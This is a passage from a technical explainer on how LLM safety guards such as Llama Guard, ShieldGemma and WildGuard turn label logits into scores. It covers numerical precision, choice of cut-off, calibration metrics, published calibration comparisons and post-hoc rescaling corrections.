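| Full method | 2.51% | 1.91% |
| No graded examples | 70.27% | 0.70% |
| Malicious question only | 1.16% | 29.26% |
| Benign question only | 48.47% | 0.17% |

With only two numbers, 0 and 1, each answer becomes a pairwise probability like the one above. That version let through 11.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.5% for 101 numbers and 2.2% for 1,000. This suggests that a finer scale helps, but because the cut-off stayed at the midpoint, a longer scale could let through fewer attacks either by ordering requests better or by shifting every grade upwards. The average can also hide how divided the model is, since a model split evenly between 0 and 100 gets the same grade as one that is certain of 50.

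### Why D is more useful than a probability near 0 or 1

The sigmoid maps large values of D to nearly the same probability. A D of 6 gives 0.9975, a D of 8 gives 0.9997 and a D of 12 gives 0.999994. Rounded to three decimals, the last two are both 1.000, though their odds differ by a factor of about 55. An analyst checking whether rewording a message weakened the verdict can see D fall from 12 to 8 but might miss the change in the probability.

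Rounding also loses this information. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, sigmoid(D) rounds to exactly 1 once D is above about 17. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that the ShieldGemma and Llama Guard examples use for the model, this happens once D is above about 6.2. Probabilities near 0 don't have this problem, because both formats can represent very small numbers precisely, but D is equally precise whether the probability is near 0 or near 1.

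D is also easier to optimise than the probability p. The slope of sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a confident verdict, so a method that follows the slope makes little progress. The slope of D is always 1 with respect to the unsafe logit and −1 with respect to the safe logit. *GradShield* (2026), which proposes a way to keep chat models safe during fine-tuning, uses a logit difference as its safety score because the usual measure, the rate of successful attacks, has no slope to follow. Its score is the logit of "I", a common start of refusals, minus the logit of "Sure", so a positive score means safe, the opposite of D.

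### How rounding limits D

D is only as precise as the logits. A bfloat16 number has 8 significant binary digits, so there are 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The spacing depends on the size of the number:

| Size of the logit | Gap between neighbouring values |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 0.03125 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.0625 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.25 |

If both label logits are between 16 and 32, D must be a multiple of 0.125. The pairwise probabilities closest to 0.5 are then 0.469 and 0.531. Both printed examples fit this pattern. D is 1 for ShieldGemma and, if the label mass was near 1, −10.125 for Llama Guard 3.

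Different messages can therefore have identical scores. Suppose that in exact arithmetic one message would have an unsafe logit of 20.05 and a safe logit of 20.00, and another message would have the reverse. All four logits round to 20, so D is 0 for both messages and no longer distinguishes a weak "unsafe" from a weak "safe". If D ranges from −12 to 12 across a test set of several thousand messages, it can take only 193 values at this spacing, so many messages must tie.

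Converting the logits to 32 bits after the model has produced them doesn't restore the lost digits, but it does prevent further loss in the softmax. The ShieldGemma example seems to include this conversion, since bfloat16 can't represent 0.7310585. A better solution is to convert the final normalised vector and the two label rows of the unembedding matrix to 32 bits before multiplying them. This removes the rounding in the last step but not in earlier layers.

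Rounding can also make D differ between two runs on the same message. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that when each step of a sum is rounded, the result depends on the order of the additions. In pure bfloat16 arithmetic, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258. Graphics processors split large sums among many parallel threads, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and software.

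*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) studies this through the gap between the two highest logits. If the gap is small enough, changing the number format, the type of graphics processor or the number of processors sharing the work can change which token ranks highest. At a guard's verdict position, the top two tokens are normally the labels, so the gap is the absolute value of D. A message with a D of 0.1 might be "unsafe" on one server and "safe" on another, while a message with a D of 10 would get the same verdict on both. In a guard that reasons first, a changed token anywhere in the reasoning can change all the text that follows, including the verdict.

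### What moving the cut-off does

Choosing the label with the larger logit is the same as flagging a message when D is above 0, or when the pairwise probability is above 0.5. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) states the rule in terms of probabilities, counting an output as safe only if "safe" is more probable than "unsafe". A tie therefore counts as unsafe, and ties do happen when logits are rounded.

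In SEALGuard, Shan and colleagues use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely of all 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary. It gives the same verdict as D only if that token is one of the labels. A cut-off of 0.5 on the full-vocabulary probability can give a different verdict from either method. If the label mass is 0.6, the pairwise probability must exceed 0.5/0.6, or 0.833, which requires a D above 1.6. If the label mass is below 0.5, no message can reach the cut-off.

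The cut-off on D does not have to be 0. A cut-off of t on the pairwise probability corresponds to a cut-off of log(t / (1 − t)) on D, so 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.1 becomes −2.2. In an invented example, three unsafe messages have D values of 3.1, 0.4 and −0.9, and three safe ones have 0.7, −1.5 and −4.0.

| Cut-off on D | Unsafe messages flagged | Safe messages flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
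| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Lowering the cut-off can raise recall and the number of false alarms, but it can't reduce either. Precision usually falls, but it can rise if the newly flagged messages are mostly unsafe, as happens here when the cut-off drops from 0 to −1.

Comparisons of guards at D = 0 can therefore be misleading. Padhi and colleagues combined several public benchmarks and used each guard's printed label as its verdict. The largest ShieldGemma model and the smaller Granite Guardian were about equally good at scoring harmful messages above harmless ones, with AUCs of 0.772 and 0.782, but their F1 scores were 0.438 and 0.674. ShieldGemma flagged 30% of the harmful messages with a precision of 0.85, while Granite Guardian flagged 75% with a precision of 0.61. Most of the gap in F1 probably comes from where D = 0 falls on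 each guard's scale. The narrow policy that Padhi and colleagues gave ShieldGemma may also have lowered its scores.

An operator can choose the cut-off from labelled examples, for instance by allowing at most 5% false alarms. The false-alarm rate may exceed that limit on other data. When Weng and colleagues chose cut-offs this way on one image benchmark and applied them to another, the average false-alarm rate was above 5% for every scoring method they tried.

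Values of D near 0 also help identify which messages people should review. Padhi and colleagues ran an early version of Granite Guardian on 11,000 unlabelled examples and sent 1,000 of the least certain to human annotators. They wanted 400 "Yes" and 600 "No" verdicts, but the guard had answered "Yes" only 409 times. The annotators therefore received nearly everything it had flagged, whether borderline or not, along with 600 borderline "No" examples.

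### What the first Llama Guard's scores made measurable

With a graded score, Inan and colleagues could compare Llama Guard with older moderation tools at every cut-off at once. The results below are AUPRC values:

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Own test set, replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
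| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard has a large lead on the first two rows partly because its training data came from the same annotators and used the same policy as the test data. OpenAI's tool had a similar advantage on OpenAI's set, where Llama Guard scored within 0.01 of it. ToxicChat is the fairest of these comparisons because none of the three had trained on it. These results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current guards.

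The graded score also let Inan and colleagues measure small effects of the prompt. On OpenAI's set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 when the prompt also included descriptions and a few examples. From printed verdicts alone, it would have been hard to tell whether a prompt change improved the ordering of messages or just made the guard stricter.

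They gave Llama 2, the model underneath Llama Guard, an AUPRC of zero on ToxicChat because its outputs were malformed instead of "safe" or "unsafe". They assigned this zero by convention, so it doesn't measure how well the model ranked the messages. Llama 2 still had a logit for each label on every message, so they could have computed D and an AUPRC from it, though the label mass was presumably very low. Even a random ordering would score about 0.13 on the ToxicChat examples that Padhi and colleagues later used, where they counted 362 of 2,853 messages as harmful.

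## How closely the scores match the rate of correct verdicts

An application might act on a guard's verdict when the pairwise probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and send everything in between to a reviewer. This rule relies on the automatic verdicts being right at least nine times in ten. The softmax doesn't guarantee this, so researchers measure a guard's calibration on labelled messages.

### Confidence and the reliability diagram

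A guard's confidence is the pairwise probability of the label it chose, so a D of 2 and a D of −2 both give a confidence of 0.881. With two labels, confidence can't fall below 0.5. If a guard is perfectly calibrated, 70% of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other confidence value.

Few verdicts in a test set have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

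Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here are ten invented verdicts in two bins:

| Bin | Confidence of each verdict | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | all but 0.65 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | all but 0.92 and one 0.98 | 0.667 | 0.950 | 0.283 |

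The lower bin holds 40% of the verdicts and the upper bin 60%, so ECE is 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.283, or 0.22. The guard is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, but ECE combines only the sizes of these gaps, so it doesn't show their direction.

ECE also comes out too high when bins hold few verdicts. If a perfectly calibrated guard gives four verdicts at a confidence of 80%, that bin's accuracy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The gap between accuracy and confidence averages 16 points by chance alone.

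### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Two other measures need no bins. With p for the probability of "unsafe", and y equal to 1 for an unsafe message and 0 for a safe one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

negative log-likelihood (NLL) = average of −log(probability given to the correct label)

The ten verdicts above have a Brier score of 0.27 and an NLL of 0.92. A guard that gave every message a probability of 0.5 would get 0.25 and 0.69. The example guard does worse on both measures, even though it is right seven times out of ten. Its two wrong verdicts in the upper bin account for 70% of the NLL.

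The Brier score averages squared errors, each of which is at most 1, but a single verdict's NLL has no upper limit. For a confident mistake, the NLL is roughly the absolute value of D. If D for a wrong verdict rises from 4 to 12, the squared error rises only from 0.96 to 1.00, while the NLL rises from about 4 to about 12.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score also depends on how well a guard's scores distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in reasoning models, describes the extreme case of a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its ECE is close to zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports a less extreme case from practice. It splits the Brier score into a calibration error and resolution, which measures how well the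 scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A language model prompted to judge answers tied for the lowest ECE in that comparison, 7%, because its scores clustered near the average, but its resolution was less than half that of the best method.

### Perfect ranking with poor calibration

A guard can also have the opposite problem. Take a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages and two imaginary guards:

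| | D, unsafe messages | D, safe messages | AUC | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 100% | 55% | 45% |
| Guard B | 8 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 98% | 48% |

Both guards rank every unsafe message above every safe one. Guard A's verdicts are all correct, but it assigns them low confidence. Guard B flags every message as unsafe with a probability near 1. Moving Guard B's cut-off from 0 to 5 would make all its verdicts correct, but an operator who trusted the reported probabilities would have no reason to move it.

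### Nine guards on twelve test sets

The usual baseline for guard calibration comes from *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They ran nine guards on twelve public test sets, used the pairwise probability as the score, and computed ECE with 15 bins. A different team built GuardReasoner. The averages below cover seven sets of prompts and four sets of replies, and exclude the twelfth set, which consists of jailbreak attempts.

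| Guard | Average ECE, prompts | Lowest and highest | Average ECE, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4%, 33.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 7.6%, 33.4% | 24.0% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 8.2%, 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 8.0%, 50.5% | 26.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 12.2%, 34.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 9.0%, 68.1% | 22.7% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4% |
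| HarmBench, Mistral version | – | – | 17.8% |
| HarmBench, Llama version | – | – | 28.0% |

The Aegis guards are NVIDIA's adaptations of Llama Guard, and the HarmBench classifiers judge whether an attack on a chat model succeeded. Every guard had an average ECE above 10%, which Liu and colleagues regard as poor. The spread within each row matters as much as the average, since someone who measured WildGuard only on its best set would expect an ECE of 4.4% but might get 33.8% on another.

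On the jailbreak set, the six guards that can classify prompts had a much higher average ECE on prompts (about 51%) than on replies (about 20%), calculated from their individual figures. The paper's printed average for prompts, 54.0%, leaves out WildGuard. Liu and colleagues suspect that a jailbreak prompt differs more from a guard's training data than the reply does. They checked whether the length of these prompts was the cause and concluded that it wasn't, although Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 49.6% on the shortest prompts to 33.4% on the longest.

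Liu and colleagues also split the replies in this set by the chat model that wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4% on replies from Solar, and WildGuard's from 9.2% on Qwen to 37.3% on Koala. They take this as a sign that guards trained on one model's replies generalise badly. But each group had only 33 to 69 replies spread over the bins, so much of the variation may be chance. WildGuard's ECE was 13.1% on the whole set but higher in eight of the ten groups, as expected if small groups inflate the measure. On replies from GPT-4, all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0%, because the attacks failed and GPT-4's refusals were easy to classify.

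### Replies judged by their prompts

Response classification should depend on what the assistant wrote. Liu and colleagues tested this on the three Llama Guards with 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replacing every reply with a single space. An empty reply can't do harm, so the probability of "safe" should always be high. Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones, and the first Llama Guard's averages were 62.1% and 29.0%. The guards were still largely classifying the prompt.

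An unsafe prompt can still raise a safe reply's unsafe score when the reply is real text instead of empty, though for Llama Guard 3 the effect is less than half as large. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the average unsafe probability by 21 points for Llama Guard 3, 29 points for WildGuard and 39 points for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma's score rose by less than one point, which Lek and colleagues attribute to its separate templates for prompts and replies.

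A guard that looks mostly at the request can make confident mistakes. It will usually be right, because in many conversations the request and the reply are either both harmful or both harmless, but it goes wrong when an assistant refuses a harmful request.

### Does overconfidence explain the ECE?

Liu and colleagues conclude that guards tend to be overconfident, since most verdicts of Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. In their appendix, they exempt both Aegis guards and MD-Judge from this conclusion. High confidence is overconfidence only if accuracy is lower, and WildGuard's result on the jailbreak prompts, an F1 of 92.8% with an ECE of 34.9%, doesn't fit that explanation.

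F1 puts a limit on the number of mistakes. If F1 is for the unsafe class, accuracy is lowest when the guard correctly passes no safe messages at all, which gives:

accuracy ≥ F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.928 / 1.072 = 0.866

WildGuard was therefore wrong on at most 13.4% of the prompts. In an overconfident bin, the gap is confidence minus accuracy, which can't exceed the bin's error rate because confidence can't exceed 1. Across all bins, overconfidence can add at most 13.4 points to the ECE, so at least 21.5 points must come from underconfidence. Confidence is never below 0.5, so no bin can be underconfident by more than 50 points, and at least 43% of the prompts must be in underconfident bins. If the share were only 43%, nearly all those verdicts would be correct with a confidence close to 50%. That would be strange for a guard whose confidence on other prompts was mostly above 90%.

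The appendix doesn't explain the mismatch, but it gives error rates for the three Llama Guards, which show the same pattern. On the HarmBench prompts, which are all unsafe, the first Llama Guard missed 49.8% and had an ECE of 68.1%. Llama Guard 3's ECE is higher than its error rate on ten of the eleven ordinary test sets. In some cases this may be real underconfidence. Llama Guard 3 missed one of the 100 plainly harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, so an average confidence of about 91% would be enough to produce its ECE of 7.6%.

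Lek and colleagues tested the same version of Llama Guard 3 on four of the same benchmarks, and a comparison with their results suggests another possibility. The F1 and error rate in the "Liu" columns are derived from the error rates in the appendix.

| Test set | F1, Liu | F1, Lek | Error rate, Liu | ECE, Liu | ECE, Lek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.79 | 0.79 | 13.0% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
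| ToxicChat | 0.54 | 0.54 | 10.7% | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| XSTest | 0.88 | 0.88 | 9.6% | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| BeaverTails | 0.69 | 0.68 | 27.2% | 32.3% | 26.6% |

The two teams' F1 scores are nearly the same, so they probably got almost the same verdicts, but Liu and colleagues' ECE is about twice as high on the first three sets. The difference therefore probably comes from the confidence values or from how each team computed ECE. One possible cause is a label token with the wrong spelling or position, which can distort D even when the generated word is correct. Liu and colleagues don't report the label mass, which might have revealed this error. Their absolute ECE values look too high, especially the 34.9% for WildGuard, but someone would need to rerun the code to check.

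*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) provides better evidence of overconfidence. It reports an accuracy of 72.5% and an ECE of 25.6% for Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, a large set of labelled prompts and replies. Here the ECE is below the error rate of 27.5%. If most of the ECE is due to overconfidence, as the paper's reliability diagrams indicate, the guard's average confidence was close to 98%.

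When a guard's confidence is almost always near 100%, its ECE is almost the same as its error rate. The two would be identical if every confidence were exactly 100%. Ranking such guards by ECE therefore mostly ranks them by accuracy.

### Measurements of newer guards

Lek and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison, which includes their own LLaDA-Guard. To estimate how probable a message is under each label, LLaDA-Guard uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. It works as follows:

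1. Put the label "unsafe" in view and hide 15% of the message's tokens at random.
2. Add up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens, and scale the sum up to the length of the message.
3. Repeat with other random choices, three in all, and average the results.
4. Do the same with the label "safe", and subtract.

The sigmoid of the difference is the probability of "unsafe", assuming that safe and unsafe messages are equally common. In the table below, F1 is an average over six test sets that contain both kinds of messages. The other columns also include a seventh test set, PHTest, in which every prompt is harmless but some sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

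| Guard | F1 | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.849 | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.781 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 0.848 | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 0.823 | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.746 | 11.9% | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.758 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.828 | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

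Llama Guard 4 has an unusually high NLL of 1.69. Answering 50% every time would give 0.69, so by this measure its probabilities are far worse than no information, although its ECE is unremarkable. The likely reason is a limited number of extremely confident mistakes. When a guard is nearly always certain, its Brier score is close to its error rate, which puts Llama Guard 4's error rate at about 12.7%. Spreading the NLL over those mistakes gives about 13 per mistake, which corresponds to a D of about 13 in the wrong direction. The same calculation gives about 4 for Qwen3Guard.

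LLaDA-Guard leads on all four measures, but it is Lek and colleagues' own model, and its ECE is less than one point better than Llama Guard 3's. On OpenAI's moderation set, its ECE was 16.0%, more than twice Llama Guard 3's. It also needs six passes per message instead of one. When Lek and colleagues tested the same weights with the ordinary method, predicting the label token directly, average F1 over five sets fell from 0.860 to 0.792. They don't give calibration results for that version, and the model had been trained for scoring whole messages. So the better calibration could come from scoring the whole message, from the training data, or from the underlying model.

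Guards are better calibrated than general-purpose models prompted to moderate. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared both kinds on the same items, about half of them harmful. On benchmarks that the guards hadn't trained on, as far as the documentation shows, four guards had an average ECE of 13%, while six general-purpose models averaged 20.5%.

Hu also computed ECE separately for harmful and harmless items, and the two can differ widely. Llama 3.1, a general model that flagged 85% of the harmless items, had an overall ECE of 36.8%, but its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

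Guards' "safe" verdicts tend to be wrong more often than their "unsafe" verdicts. On BeaverTails, the error rates from Liu and colleagues imply that about 37% of Llama Guard 3's "safe" verdicts were wrong, compared with about 6% of its "unsafe" verdicts. A confidence of 95% therefore deserves much more trust when the verdict is "unsafe".

### Hard labels and shortcuts

Guards learn from labels that are either "safe" or "unsafe". Binary labels alone needn't cause overconfidence. If 100 training messages look the same to the model and annotators called 80 of them unsafe, the loss is lowest when D is log(80/20), or about 1.4, which gives a probability of 0.8. Overconfidence develops when a large model can tell nearly all its training examples apart. The loss for a correctly classified example is always above zero, so further training keeps pushing D away from zero. Nothing in the training data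 penalises this, and the model remains confident on unfamiliar messages even though it is less accurate on them.

Lek and colleagues blame the single label token, because a model can predict it from any feature that separates the two classes in training, and training doesn't push it to account for the rest of the message. This fits the guards' jump to near certainty at the words "credit card details". But LLaDA-Guard's own training also includes a loss on hard labels, and a label-token guard can be well calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured an ECE of 4.3% for a guard for text and images that outputs only a label. The guard that reasoned first did worse in that comparison. Its scores were practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, and it kept about a tenth of its recall when false alarms were limited to 1% of safe messages.

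Pinneri and Louizos provide some evidence that softer targets help. They paraphrased chat replies and trained each guard to give all versions of a reply the same score, which they computed from the guard's own scores instead of a human label. For Llama Guard 3, ECE on BeaverTails fell from 25.6% to 18.3%, while accuracy rose by only two points. For the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, ECE rose from 8.7% to 12.7%. The method seems to reduce overconfidence when a guard has a lot of it, but to do harm otherwise.

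Before this training, confidence often poorly predicted whether a verdict would stay the same after the reply was reworded. Of the replies that Llama Guard 3 scored as unsafe with at least 75% confidence, half had a paraphrase that changed the verdict to "safe".

### Wrong labels and different policies

Some of the measured error comes from the test labels. If annotators mislabelled 10% of a test set, a guard that was always right and always certain would have an ECE of 10%. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items under the benchmarks' policies. Their chance-corrected agreement with the existing labels was 0.89 and 0.87, which on balanced items means they disagreed with about 6% of the labels. Label noise at that rate could explain a few percentage points of ECE, but hardly 25.

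Some messages also have no single right answer, which a yes-or-no label doesn't show. *ProbGuard* (2026) therefore compares guards' scores with a graded estimate of risk for the opening words of a reply, when the rest could still be safe or unsafe.

A larger problem is that benchmarks and guards have different policies. BeaverTails covers 14 kinds of harm, including animal abuse and financial crime, while ShieldGemma has policies for four. If someone asks ShieldGemma whether a reply about tax fraud contains hate speech, a confident "No" is correct. But BeaverTails labels the reply as harmful, so the answer counts as a confident mistake in the ECE.

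A guard's ECE can rise when a benchmark applies a different policy from the guard's own. Suppose a guard judges 100 replies with 95% confidence each, and 95 verdicts are right under its own policy. Its ECE is zero. Now suppose the same verdicts are scored against a benchmark with one more forbidden category, and 20 of the replies the guard had rightly passed fall into that category. Only 75 verdicts now count as correct, and the ECE is 20%. The guard's probabilities haven't changed, but they estimate how likely each verdict is to be right under the guard's policy, not the benchmark's.

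ShieldGemma's results on BeaverTails differ widely between studies. Pinneri and Louizos tested the 9-billion-parameter version and measured an accuracy of 47.6% and an ECE of 48.3%, while Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 21.1% for the same version. Using different policies in the prompt could produce such a gap, but neither team tested this. Liu and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their study because it judges one policy at a time. In Hu's comparison, it missed half of all harmful items, including most of the harms in BeaverTails.

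Policies can also differ in strictness. On OpenAI's moderation set, Qwen3Guard ranked messages nearly as well as Llama Guard 3, with an AUPRC of 0.86 against 0.87, but its ECE was 26.9% against 7.1%. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts "controversial" messages as unsafe. If OpenAI's annotators considered many of those messages acceptable, much of the 26.9% comes from Qwen3Guard applying a stricter policy than theirs.

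None of these studies relabelled a guard's confident mistakes under the guard's own policy, which would separate real miscalibration from such disagreements. Hu's relabelling used the benchmarks' policies, so it could detect careless labels but not a mismatch between the benchmark's policy and the guard's.

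## Calibrating the score by rescaling and shifting it

If a guard's probabilities are unreliable, an operator can adjust D after the guard produces it, which takes less work than retraining the guard. Researchers have tried four simple methods on guards and similar classifiers. Each replaces D with aD + b, where a is a positive number that rescales the score and b shifts it.

### Four corrections in one form

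Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. This changes the score from D, the difference between the label logits, to D/T. When T is 2, a score of 4 becomes 2, and the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.982 to 0.881. A T below 1 raises confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) calls temperature scaling the simplest correction and often the most effective.

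According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), the usual way to choose T is to minimise the negative log-likelihood on a labelled validation set. Suppose a guard gives every message a D of 5 or −5, which means 99.3% confidence, but only 88% of its verdicts are correct. The loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, at 88%. That corresponds to a D of about 2 or −2, so the best T is about 5/2, or 2.5.

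A single T treats both verdicts alike, which is a problem when one is more reliable than the other. On BeaverTails, about 94% of Llama Guard 3's "unsafe" verdicts were right, but only 63% of its "safe" verdicts were. If every D were 5 or −5, the best T would give every verdict a confidence of 73%, the overall accuracy. ECE would then be zero, even though 73% is far too low for "unsafe" and too high for "safe".

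Platt scaling can handle this case because it fits both a and b, using a logistic regression with D as its only input. Here, a = 0.33 and b = 1.11 turn a D of 5 into about 2.75 (94% unsafe) and a D of −5 into about −0.53 (37% unsafe). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero. If the fit produces a negative a, the scores rank messages backwards, and the program has probably swapped the two labels.

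Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) tested it on GPT-3, whose accuracy varied widely with the format of the prompt. The method gives the model an input with no content, such as "N/A" or a space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. It divides each label's probability by the probability of that label on the blank input, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The rescaling cancels in the ratio of the two labels:

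new p(unsafe) / new p(safe) = [p(unsafe) / p(safe)] ÷ [blank p(unsafe) / blank p(safe)]

Taking logarithms gives new D = D − D(blank).

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, instead estimate the bias from real inputs. They average each label's probability over a batch of unlabelled messages and use those averages in place of the blank probabilities.

| Correction | a | b | Data needed |
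|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1/T | 0 | labelled messages |
| Platt scaling | fitted | fitted | labelled messages |
| Contextual calibration | 1 | −D(blank) | one blank input |
| Batch calibration | 1 | −log(average p(unsafe) / average p(safe)) | unlabelled messages |

### What these corrections can change

Because a is positive, a message with a higher D has a higher aD + b, so none of the four methods changes the ranking of messages or the AUC when a and b are fixed. But batch calibration recomputes b for each batch, so it can reorder two messages from different batches.

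Temperature scaling also preserves the sign of D, so it doesn't change any verdicts at the usual cut-off of 0, including inconsistent ones. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, Llama Guard 3 gave the reply "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and a paraphrase about preventing unauthorized access a score of 0.90, so the two replies get opposite verdicts at any temperature.

Adding a shift b to D has the same effect as moving the cut-off from 0 to −b, so the verdict changes for messages with a D between those two values.

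A shift also changes which messages look uncertain. With D values of 0.5 and −1.5, the first message is closer to the cut-off and would go to a human reviewer first. Adding 1.13 gives 1.63 and −0.37, so the second message would go first. Hu notes that temperature scaling can't improve the choice of messages for review, because it keeps the original order.

### Blank messages and the word "unsafe"

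To find the shift for contextual calibration, Liu and colleagues gave six guards a prompt that contained only a space. Llama Guard's probability of "safe" was 75.5%, so D(blank) is log(0.245/0.755), or −1.13. Subtracting D(blank) from every D raises each one by 1.13. For example, a message with an unsafe probability of 0.30 has a D of −0.85, which becomes 0.28. Its unsafe probability rises to 0.57, so its verdict changes to "unsafe". The verdict also changes for every other message with an original unsafe probability between 0.245 and 0.5.

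They also tried a prompt that contained only the word "unsafe". The last column below is calculated from their probabilities.

| Guard | P(safe), space | P(safe), "unsafe" | Rise in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% | 2.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% | 2.1 |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% | 1.4 |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% | 1.7 |
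| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% | 2.9 |

The word changed the verdict of only two guards, Llama Guard and Aegis Permissive, since Aegis Defensive had already flagged the space. WildGuard's D rose slightly more than Llama Guard's, although its probability dropped by only 7.5 points, compared with 57 for Llama Guard. WildGuard's verdict stayed the same because its D for the space was so low, at about −5.3. A one-word message is unusual, so this test is weak evidence about the word's effect inside a sentence.

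The results for the space point to a problem with contextual calibration itself. The method assumes that a blank input should favour neither label. This makes sense when a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, because "N/A" is neither. But a message that contains only a space is harmless, so WildGuard is right to give it a 99.5% probability of being safe. Contextual calibration treats this correct answer as bias and adds 5.3 to every D, so the guard flags any message with an original unsafe probability above 0.5%.

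### How well the corrections worked

Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration to all nine guards in their study. For temperature scaling, they fitted T on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous, and used the same T on every other test set. For contextual calibration, they used a space as the blank input. For batch calibration, they treated each test set as one batch. The table gives average ECE for four of the guards.

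| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, replies | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard, replies | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| HarmBench-Mistral, replies | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

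The largest improvement here is 3.2 points, while contextual calibration raised MD-Judge's ECE by 21.9 points. The uncorrected values are probably too high, for the reasons given in the previous section. Whatever inflated them may have affected the corrections too.

Temperature scaling did almost nothing for prompts. The prompt averages include XSTest, the set used to choose T. Without XSTest, the average changed by less than one point for each of the six guards that classify prompts, and it rose for three of them, including Llama Guard 3. Temperature scaling helped more with replies, lowering the average for eight of the nine guards. The exception, MD-Judge, got worse on all four sets of replies, probably because it wasn't overconfident to begin with.

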